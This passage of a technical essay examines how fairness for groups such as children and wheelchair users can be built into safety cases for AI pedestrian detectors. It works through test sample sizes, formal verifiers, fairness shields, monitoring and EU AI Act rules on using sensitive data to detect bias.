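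All this takes considerable work. Following AMLAS produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, and Borg and colleagues found that even a system for very simple conditions needed a large safety case. Adding groups mostly adds work to the requirements, the data and the tests, so it does not multiply the whole case.

### When the detector fails for children

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, show how a developer can trace a failure for one group to a repair. They connected a common detector, YOLOv5, to a simulated car and varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather. The system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. They recorded small size as an "obstacle", a condition that prevents the system from meeting its goal, and tried several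 repairs:

- A larger version of the detector scored 17% higher on average precision, but the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of simulated children reduced collisions from 100% to zero in the scenarios that had failed in normal weather.
- Retraining on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8%, or two of 25 runs, without any retraining.

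The late braking probably had a cause other than the larger model's slower processing, which is the researchers' explanation. The larger model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time. The successful repairs are also less certain than the percentages suggest, because there were few runs and the retrained detector was both trained and tested on simulated children. The study is useful for a safety case because it compares changes to the data, the model and the braking rule against the same requirement. A developer should try all three before claiming that nothing more can be done for children.

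Bennaceur and colleagues also allow repair by revising the requirement or the conditions of use. They separate valid failures from "spurious" ones that occur outside those conditions, such as in extreme fog, and leave people to judge which failures are acceptable. Excluding extreme fog is reasonable if the car can recognise it and slow down. But if small pedestrians were excluded, the detector would meet the requirement even though the car would still encounter children. An assessor should treat any change that removes a group from the conditions of use as a change to the safety of the product.

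### Choosing groups and accepting a remaining gap

HSE's test for hypothetical persons is a good starting point for the list of groups. To apply it, the developer can begin with crash records and published detector tests, then ask which people look or move differently on camera. Organisations of disabled people, schools and road safety officers are likely to know of cases that engineers would miss, such as a wheelchair user who travels backwards. The developer should also record which groups it rejected and why, so that an assessor can challenge those decisions.

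*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) offers a way to organise this work by linking each fairness hazard to the decision point where its effects may appear, and then to the requirement that controls it. The study is about recruitment, but the same links suit a detector. For example, the hazard might be that the system misses children, the decision point is the confidence threshold for braking, and the control is the limit on missed children. The study found that practitioners were needed to validate the hazards and judge whether the controls were proportionate.

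A gap in risk between groups can remain after every group meets its limit. In the braking example, equal miss rates still leave a child with three times an adult's risk, because drivers brake in time for fewer of the missed children. The developer should not be the only one to accept this gap, because it saves money by doing nothing more to reduce it. A sensible division of work is for the regulator to set the limit, the developer to list the further measures it considered, with their costs and likely effects, an independent assessor to check that list, and the approval authority to accept the gap in writing and set a review date. PRAISE would also give the people affected a part in the decision.

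### Frameworks for collecting the evidence

The developer also has to keep the evidence up to date as the model changes. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, propose doing this in two stages. During planning, a multidisciplinary team and stakeholders agree on the fairness goal and the claims that would support it. During development and use, software collects evidence for those claims from test results and standard documents about the data and the model. In the paper, "justified" evidence means evidence based on measurable and reproducible results.

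Their software keeps a fairness log, which records the sensitive characteristics in the data, the numbers of correct and incorrect results, and each group's result on each fairness measure, with the threshold. For the original braking detector, an entry would show 1,000 children, 50 misses, a miss rate of 5% and a limit of 2.5%. If the developer repeated the test after every retraining, the log would show immediately when a new version missed a larger share of children.

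They demonstrate the method on FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Their goal was for the model to serve the Global South as fairly as the Global North, so they tested it on Indian financial news. Its accuracy was 57%, compared with a reported 88% on its original data. Yet three standard fairness measures, including equal opportunity, showed no significant difference between groups.

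These two results make a simple claim of fairness hard to support. A model that is much less accurate on Indian news may serve Indian companies badly even if a comparison between groups finds no gap. However, the fall in accuracy does not prove the model is unfair, because the Indian articles may be harder to classify or carry different kinds of labels. The log would contain both numbers, but someone would still have to decide which one is relevant to the claim.

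The study was a walkthrough by the framework's designers, using a public model and public data, and its claims did not cover every stage of development. It therefore did not test whether a company's staff and stakeholders could agree on the claims, whether an assessor would find the argument convincing, or whether collecting evidence this way makes products fairer.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) start with users' ethical requirements for a system, then ask for evidence and expert validation. They adapt STPA, which safety engineers use to trace a loss back to the actions and causes that could produce it. In their main example, the loss is that users cannot get an understandable explanation of a decision. Giving a wrong explanation could lead to this loss, and the cause might be that the developer chose an unsuitable method. From this analysis they derive requirements, each with a way to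 verify it, such as a demonstration or a test. The supplier answers a questionnaire about the requirements, an ethics validator sends back unsatisfactory answers for more work, and a regulator checks the result.

E-LENS's strength is that it requires a named role to accept every answer. But its case study, on software that shortlists job applicants, reports no measured fairness results, so it shows only how the questionnaire works. E-LENS also starts from users, which suits a braking system poorly. Zhou and Chen define users as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions, which in a car means the driver. They let the general public read the assurance case but leave the public out of their model of who depends on whom. No requirements would cover a child crossing the road unless someone added them, so for this kind of product the hazard analysis has to come first.

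### Objections an assessor should raise

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case a defeater, and often phrase it as a sentence beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six published safety arguments into seven categories: faulty logic, changes in the operating context, weak evidence, poor requirements, flaws in the system's structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. The examples come from small drones, but most of the categories apply to fairness. One logical error, the fallacy of division, is to assume that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. A developer commits it by arguing that the detector meets its limit for children because it meets it for pedestrians overall.

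For the braking system, the claim is that the detector misses no more than 2.5% of any listed group. An assessor could raise the following defeaters.

| The claim holds unless... | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|
| the list omits a group at higher risk, such as people who use walking frames | A test of that group, or evidence that the detector finds its members as easily as a group already tested |
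| "child" is a proxy label, because annotators guessed age from height | A check of the labels against people of known age |
| the test images are easier than the road, for example because no parked cars hide anyone | A comparison of test and road conditions for each group, and new images where they differ |
| the developer trained the detector on the test images | A new test on images that the developer has never seen |
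| the test scored single images, while the hazard concerns whole encounters | A test with image sequences and the car's real braking rule |
| drivers brake less often than assumed once they trust the system | Observation of drivers who use it, or a limit that does not rely on the driver |
| the road changes, for example because more children ride in cargo bikes | Monitoring, with a stated event that triggers a new test |

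A developer can answer some objections only by narrowing the claim. If it has no adequate test involving people who use walking frames, it can say so and remove them from the list. The claim is then true, but those people are no safer, and the authority has to decide whether to approve a car with that gap in the evidence.

Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit reviewers' imagination, especially with new technology. An assessor should therefore use such a table as a minimum and also ask people from the affected groups how the system might fail them.

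### Safety cases for driving models and general-purpose AI

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends safety cases to models that combine vision, language and driving actions. It considers cars that follow users' instructions, such as "reverse" or "overtake". Its patterns support two claims, that the system rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and divide each claim by situation, such as an intersection or a lane change. The paper applies the patterns to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

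The patterns contain no claim about groups of road users, and Yu and colleagues leave ethical decisions in traffic to future work. A developer could add a claim about these groups without changing the method. For example, the goal that the car rejects a dangerous instruction to reverse could have separate branches for an adult, a small child and a wheelchair user behind the car. Yoldas and colleagues found that some language models changed their decision to stop when a description mentioned a pedestrian's gender or disability. The safety case for a driving model of this kind therefore also needs a claim that such details do not make the model less likely to stop.

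In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates for AI systems in general. They found that safety cases often don't specify what would be acceptable. Many claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without setting a threshold or establishing how safe the baseline was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates therefore require developers to state their comparisons and thresholds, the quality of evidence they need, and which changes require a new assessment.

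These rules would improve a fairness requirement too. "No worse than the previous version" should mean no worse for any listed group, and an update to the model should trigger new tests for all of them. These tests are especially important for products built on another company's general-purpose model, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, may change without notice. But the templates alone do not make a fairness claim precise. In one short example, a system for evaluating documents counts as acceptable partly because it "passed fairness and robustness tests with > 95% success". The example does not specify the groups, the measure or what counts as success, so an assessor would find it no easier to check than the requirement that a detector be unbiased.

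## Whether fairness can be shown to the standard certifiers demand

Once a fairness requirement specifies its groups, measure and limit, the developer needs evidence that the component meets it. Tests estimate error rates from a sample of encounters, formal proofs cover every input in a defined set, and monitoring records outcomes after the product enters service. Tests can support a limit on each group's miss rate if they include enough people from each group. Proofs give stronger evidence, but so far they work only for fairly small models and a narrower kind of claim.

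### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a test includes n encounters with children and the detector misses none of them. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

In their aviation example, Durand and colleagues would allow a landing system to fail to find the runway once in 10,000 approaches. To show that a detector misses children less often than that, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters with children without a miss. A single miss raises the number to about 47,400. Results for adults don't show how reliably the system detects children, so each group needs its own 30,000 encounters.

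With a limit of 2.5%, only 119 clean encounters are enough. But a detector that really misses 2% of children, and so meets the limit, has only a 9% chance of getting through 119 encounters without a miss. A useful test also has to give a good detector a reasonable chance of passing. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test and usually aim for 80%. If p₀ is the limit and p₁ the detector's true miss rate, the number needed is about

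n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power. For a limit of 2.5% and a true rate of 2%, n is about 5,600. The earlier test on 1,000 children, which allowed 16 misses, would fail such a detector nearly four times in five.

A comparison between two groups needs more people, because both miss rates are uncertain. To tell 2.0% from 2.5% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

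n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.005² ≈ 13,800 per group

If a parity requirement is met whenever a test finds no significant difference between groups, developers benefit from testing few people. A test of 500 adults and 500 children would detect a difference between rates of 2.0% and 2.5% only about 8% of the time. A per-group limit with a stated confidence level gives developers a reason to collect more data, because even a good detector is likely to fail a small test. A certifier who prefers parity can create the same incentive by requiring positive evidence that the gap is below a tolerance. If both groups' true rates are 2%, showing that children's rate is less than half a percentage point higher than adults' takes about 9,700 people per group.

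The totals grow quickly with the number of groups. The table gives them for the four groups in the checkable requirement given earlier and for the 36 combinations of age, sex, skin tone and wheelchair use.

| What the test should show | Per group | 4 groups | 36 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1 in 10,000, with no misses | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1.08 million |
| Miss rate below 2.5%, when it is really 2% | 5,600 | 22,400 | 202,000 |
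| A difference between 2.0% and 2.5% | 13,800 | 55,200 | 497,000 |

Even these totals are too low if the detector has to pass the test for every group. With an 80% chance of passing each of 36 independent tests, a good detector would pass them all only 0.03% of the time. For the 2.5% limit, raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 14,700 encounters per group, or 530,000 in all. The confidence level doesn't need to be adjusted for the number of groups, because a detector that exceeds the limit for one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test.

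The calculations also assume that the encounters are independent. Ten images of the same child on the same street are worth little more than one. If a test contains N encounters, with m for each person, and the correlation between misses of the same person is ρ, it provides about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent encounters. With ten images each of 1,000 children and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 images are worth about 1,800.

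The same arithmetic applies to ordinary safety claims. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take three billion failure-free approaches, which nobody could fly. Aviation engineers instead combine components and argue that they are unlikely to fail together. A carmaker could try this with a camera and a radar that both detect children. About 300 encounters without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% for each sensor, and the two together would miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 children if their failures were independent. But a small body may be hard for both sensors to detect, so the carmaker would have to test for joint failures with children instead of assuming that the independence it had shown for adults also holds for them.

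### Pooling and simulated people

Some groups are so rare that ordinary driving will never produce enough encounters with them. If one pedestrian in 5,000 were a child in a wheelchair, a fleet would have to record 28 million pedestrians to include 5,600 such children.

A statistician can reduce the number by pooling, which uses results from similar groups to improve the estimate for a small one. In the earlier example, the detector missed 6 of 50 children in wheelchairs (12%) and 2% of children on foot. Suppose the statistician gives the 2% rate the weight of 200 encounters. The estimate for children in wheelchairs is then (6 + 4) / (50 + 200), or 4%. This estimate is less sensitive to chance than 12%, but it is lower mainly because the statistician assumed the groups were similar, which is what the test was supposed to check. Pooling is therefore more useful for deciding which groups to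 investigate than for showing that a group meets its limit.

Pooling test results works better when it is based on the physical causes of misses. If misses depended only on a person's height in the image, contrast and visible body parts, tests on distant adults would provide evidence about nearby children. The developer would still need to test on a moderate number of real children to check that nothing else mattered.

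Simulators remove the shortage of test subjects, since they can generate 30,000 encounters with children in wheelchairs. This eliminates most of the sampling error but not the error in the simulator. If the miss rate in simulation could differ from the real one by one percentage point, no amount of simulated driving can show a real rate below 1 in 10,000. The simulator might also be least accurate for rare groups, because its designers had few real examples to copy. A simulated failure is strong evidence when engineers can reproduce it on a test track. A simulated pass needs support from real encounters with the same group.

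### A held-out test inside the training program

Developers can build a statistical test into the process that produces the model. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues provide software for this in *Seldonian Toolkit*. The user writes the requirement as an inequality, for example that the rates of positive decisions for men and women differ by no more than 0.15, and chooses an acceptable chance of violating it.

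The program then splits the data into two parts. It uses the "candidate data" to train one model that should perform well and satisfy the requirement. It tests this model on the "safety data", which it did not use in training, and calculates how large the violation could plausibly be on new data. If the requirement holds with the chosen confidence, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

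Safety requirements can take the same form. Hoag and colleagues give the example that an update to an insulin pump's model must cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than the previous version. Their demonstration is about fairness and uses invented data on house prices in two postal areas. Ordinary linear regression always violated the requirement that predictions be similarly accurate in both areas. The Seldonian program never violated it, but its predictions were less accurate, and it needed about 1,000 data points before it returned any model.

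Refusing to return a model when the evidence is weak matches how certification works, because the applicant has to show that a product is safe. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions. The people the model encounters later must come from the same population as the safety data, and the group labels must be correct. Hoag and colleagues mention separate Seldonian algorithms for cases where the training and deployment populations differ. The amount of data needed also depends on the statistical bound. They name Hoeffding's inequality as one option, which gives

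true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With a measured miss rate of 2%, a limit of 2.5% and a δ of 5%, n is about 60,000. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs about 3,000, so the choice of bound can decide whether a small group's data are enough.

A developer can also undermine the guarantee by testing new models until one passes. If each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a fresh safety test, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64%. The certifier should therefore keep the final test data and limit the number of attempts, which would also make audits harder to manipulate.

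### What a formal verifier checks

A formal verifier can reach a conclusion about inputs that nobody has tested. For individual fairness, the usual question is whether two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, can ever receive different decisions. If f is the model and x and x′ are such a pair, the verifier tries to prove that

f(x) = f(x′) for every such pair in the input domain

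or to find a pair for which this is false.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, explain the method with a tiny network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and experience from zero to five years, so there are 30 possible pairs of a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. The verifier calculates the range of outputs for all the women and for all the men in a region of inputs. If every output in both ranges leads to the same decision, it certifies the whole region. If not, it splits the region and tries again. After one split, it certifies the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and after another, the six pairs with a score of 3. The remaining 12 include a pair with a score of 1 and three years' experience, in which the network accepts the woman and rejects the man.

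A verifier is unnecessary for 30 pairs, but the same steps work when the inputs are continuous and there are infinitely many pairs. The result can be a proof that the model is fair for some percentage of inputs, such as at least 80%. This is a percentage of possible inputs, not of people, so the uncertified 20% might include most of the people who will use the system.

Verifiers built for robustness do not solve this problem because they check small changes around a given input. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes individual fairness as a global property, which has to hold for pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space. Extending a robustness check to the whole space would mean trying to prove that the model makes the same decision about everyone. Fairness verifiers instead run two copies of the network side by side, one for each input in the pair.

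Network size is the main technical limit. Kim and colleagues found that Fairify, the only earlier tool for this task they knew of, could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons. It often hit the 30-minute limit on problems that their own method finished in seconds. Their networks predicted income, credit risk, reoffending and responses to bank marketing from tables of data. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a tool that follows the possible computation paths through a network to find unfair pairs. It can also prove that none exist if it explores every path, but larger networks have too many paths to explore.

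*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness to a verification toolbox that also covers robustness for images, video and power grids. One of its image experiments used a network with 2,304 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, and tested whether rounding errors equivalent to storing one layer's parameters in eight bits could change the network's answers. The paper's method proved that the answers for 69 of 100 images could not change, while an earlier method proved this for 13. Such a proof would help a developer who has to fit a model onto a small processor, but the experiment does not show that exact methods can handle a pedestrian detector, which can have millions of parameters.

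For networks too large to analyze exactly, Tumlin and colleagues offer a sampling-based mode that gives a probabilistic guarantee. An assessor should therefore treat it as a form of testing and ask how the developer chose the samples.

The second difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that a camera image has no separate variable for age or disability. To change an adult into a child, an engineer has to alter thousands of pixels, usually with another learned model. Any proof would then apply to the images this model generates, but not to real children. Even a complete proof would not establish the miss rate.

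Proof is more useful for models with a few named inputs. For example, if a device recommends drug doses from a patient's measurements, age, sex and ethnicity, its developer could prove that changing only the patient's recorded ethnicity never changes the dose by more than a set amount. No finite test could establish this. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which attributes should make no difference, because some drugs require different doses for women and men.

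When the verifier finds an unfair pair, the developer still has to repair the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes this point and aims to build individual fairness into training, so that the finished network comes with a certificate.

### Certificates for groups and changing populations

Some verifiers check group measures instead of pairs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a recent method that repeatedly splits the input domain and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probabilities that a group measure compares. The method needs a mathematical description of the population, because the probability of a positive decision for women depends on which women apply. The proof is exact for the described population, but the developer needs ordinary data to show that the description fits real people.

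Distributional certificates address part of this problem by covering a range of populations. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's overall performance on a population that satisfies a fairness condition and lies within a set distance of the training population. *FairDP* (2023) certifies group measures for models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. Its certificates still held when the researchers somewhat changed the mix of groups and outcomes in the test data.

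Such certificates suit fairness well, because the mix of people often changes when a product enters a new city or hospital. But they are likely to be weak for rare errors. Total variation distance, a common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to the same event. If the children in the test and the children on the road are a distance γ apart, then without further information the developer can conclude only that

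miss rate on the road ≤ miss rate in the test + γ

If the measured rate is 2% and the distance between the two collections of street scenes is 0.01, the real rate could be as high as 3%. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the distance would have to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, and nobody can measure it that precisely. The bound can be much tighter if it is known what kind of change to expect, such as more rain but the same children.

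Manufacturers may also want to prove fairness without revealing their model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines cryptographic schemes for this. One of them, FairProof, gives each client a certificate with the model's decision and a lower bound on a measure of individual fairness for that client's data. It doesn't rely on a reference data set, which a dishonest company could forge. But it issues certificates only during use, so it guarantees nothing before deployment. A rejected loan applicant could still use a certificate to decide whether to complain, but in emergency braking it would arrive too late to act on.

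### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can supply far more encounters than a test. A fleet that encountered 1,000 children a day would record 30,000 encounters in a month. These would also happen in real conditions, so the developer would not have to argue that a test track resembles the road.

These children bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before approval. Monitoring works best as a check on a claim that already has reasonable support. It reveals large faults quickly. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would have a 95% chance of missing at least one child within the first 3,000 encounters, or three days. A rate only slightly above the limit could take years to confirm. An authority could therefore approve a small fleet first and let it grow as the number of encounters with each group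 increased.

The calculation assumes that somebody learns of every miss. In practice the developer depends on indirect signs, such as hard braking by the driver. If drivers also brake less often for children, the monitoring will underestimate the problem.

### Fairness shields

A monitor can also intervene. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a second program, called a shield, between a classifier and its final decisions. For each person, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for changing it. It counts how many people from each group have appeared and how many it has accepted. It then calculates how to keep the gap between the groups within a limit by the end of a fixed period at the lowest total penalty, and keeps or reverses the recommendation to match.

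The shield does not need access to the classifier's internals, and it guarantees the result for every sequence of people, not only on average. In experiments with data on income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, classifiers without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while those with a shield designed for a single fixed period never broke it.

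On German credit data, with a permitted gap of ten percentage points between men and women, the loss of accuracy was 0.3% to 1.4% for demographic parity and 52% to 54% for equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also requires the shield to be given the correct answer after each decision, but a bank may never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

Guarantees over repeated periods are harder to give. Suppose that in the first period one person from group A and 99 from group B apply, and the system rejects them all. In the second period, 99 from group A and one from group B apply, and the system accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period, but over both periods the system has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B. Cano and colleagues developed one type of shield that accounts for the whole history, and it stayed within the limit in every run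 of their experiments. Its formal guarantee still requires enough people from each group, and the shield stops intervening when there are too few.

More recent shields intervene more gradually. The shield in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes more unequal. After an initial period, it keeps the gap within a wide range with high probability, and in the long run it moves the gap toward a narrower range. In tests on 500 people at a time, it ended with an average gap of 2.6 percentage points after about 25 reversals, compared with 7.2 points after about six for the older shield that uses the whole history.

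All these methods are poorly suited to a safety function. Suppose a braking system has recently missed a larger share of children than of adults, and a shield has to close the gap. The shield relies on the detector's output, so it cannot make the car brake for a child the detector missed. It can only cancel braking for people the detector has found. To equalise the rates, it would therefore have to let the car hit an adult, which is an extreme form of levelling down.

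A safety shield overrides a controller because of danger in the current situation. Cano Córdoba, for example, used shields in simulated vehicles to prevent collisions with other road users. A fairness shield overrides a decision because of what happened to other people earlier, so two patients with identical scans could receive different results depending on who came before them. That would violate individual fairness, and the certifier's tests on single scans would not reliably show how the device behaves.

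A shield is easier to accept if it can only add protection. A drowsiness monitor could give extra warnings to a group it had served badly, though this would also cause more false alarms. Cano and colleagues also suggest using shields to adjust recommendations before a human expert sees them. This might suit software that suggests which patients should get the next free appointments, provided the doctor knows about the adjustment and can reverse it. For braking, if the gap between groups is large, the developer should repair the detector and the operator should restrict where the car can drive in the meantime.

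### Missing labels and the law on sensitive data

Group tests and most of these shields require a group label for each person. Street images come without these labels, so annotators have to guess them from what they see. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the detector misses 5% of children and 2% of adults, and a fifth of the people labelled as children are really short adults, the measured miss rate for children will be 4.4%.

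Leaving out people whom annotators can't label can cause a larger error. Suppose annotators can label 900 of 1,000 children, and the detector misses 30 of them. The other 100 are too small or blurred to label, and the detector misses 20 of those. The reported miss rate will be 3.3%, but the true rate is 5%, because the people hardest to label are also the hardest to detect. An assessor should ask for the miss rate among unlabelled people, then recalculate the results with those people added to each group in turn to see how bad they could be.

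Labels can also be legally sensitive. European data protection law gives special protection to certain categories of data, including racial or ethnic origin and health, according to the National Law Review. Skin-tone labels may reveal ethnic origin, and records of wheelchair use may reveal something about a person's health. Age and sex are not special categories, so a test that compares children with adults raises fewer problems.

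Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) analyses the provision in light of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission to developers and users of all AI systems and models (proposal available from the Council of the European Union). European data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data should still be allowed only when strictly necessary and that the law should define its scope clearly.

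IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the text now in force, published by the European Union, a new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5). It lets developers of high-risk systems, organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models process sensitive data, but only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For those newly included, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the article does not oblige them to look for it.

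Article 4a already applies, although the duty to examine data for bias will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The legislators wanted developers to be able to prepare. A developer must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under documented controls;
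- no other party receives or has access to the data;
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Some of these conditions conflict with what a certifier needs. If no other party may access the data, an independent assessor may be unable to check the labels or repeat the test. Once the data is deleted, the developer may have no labelled data left for testing the next version. The condition on synthetic data is easier to meet. A developer can use the sample-size calculations and the limits of its simulator to explain why it needs real people, and how many.

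Like Article 10, Article 4a does not apply directly to high-risk systems in cars, aircraft and machinery, so the permission is also missing where it would be most useful for road safety. Read literally, the Act lets the maker of a tumour detector use patients' ethnic origin to look for bias but gives no such permission to the maker of a pedestrian detector. That maker would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people in the images. The Commission could extend the permission to vehicles when it writes the vehicle rules, because it has to take Article 10 into account and Article 10 refers to Article 4a.

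Getting consent from passers-by is impractical, but a certifier could recruit consenting volunteers, including adults and children with and without wheelchairs, and record them on closed roads. The volunteers would state their own age and disability, which would solve the labelling problem. Suppose each volunteer takes part in 50 varied encounters and the correlation between misses of the same person is 0.1. Supporting the 2.5% limit would then take about 660 volunteers in each group, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 3,500.
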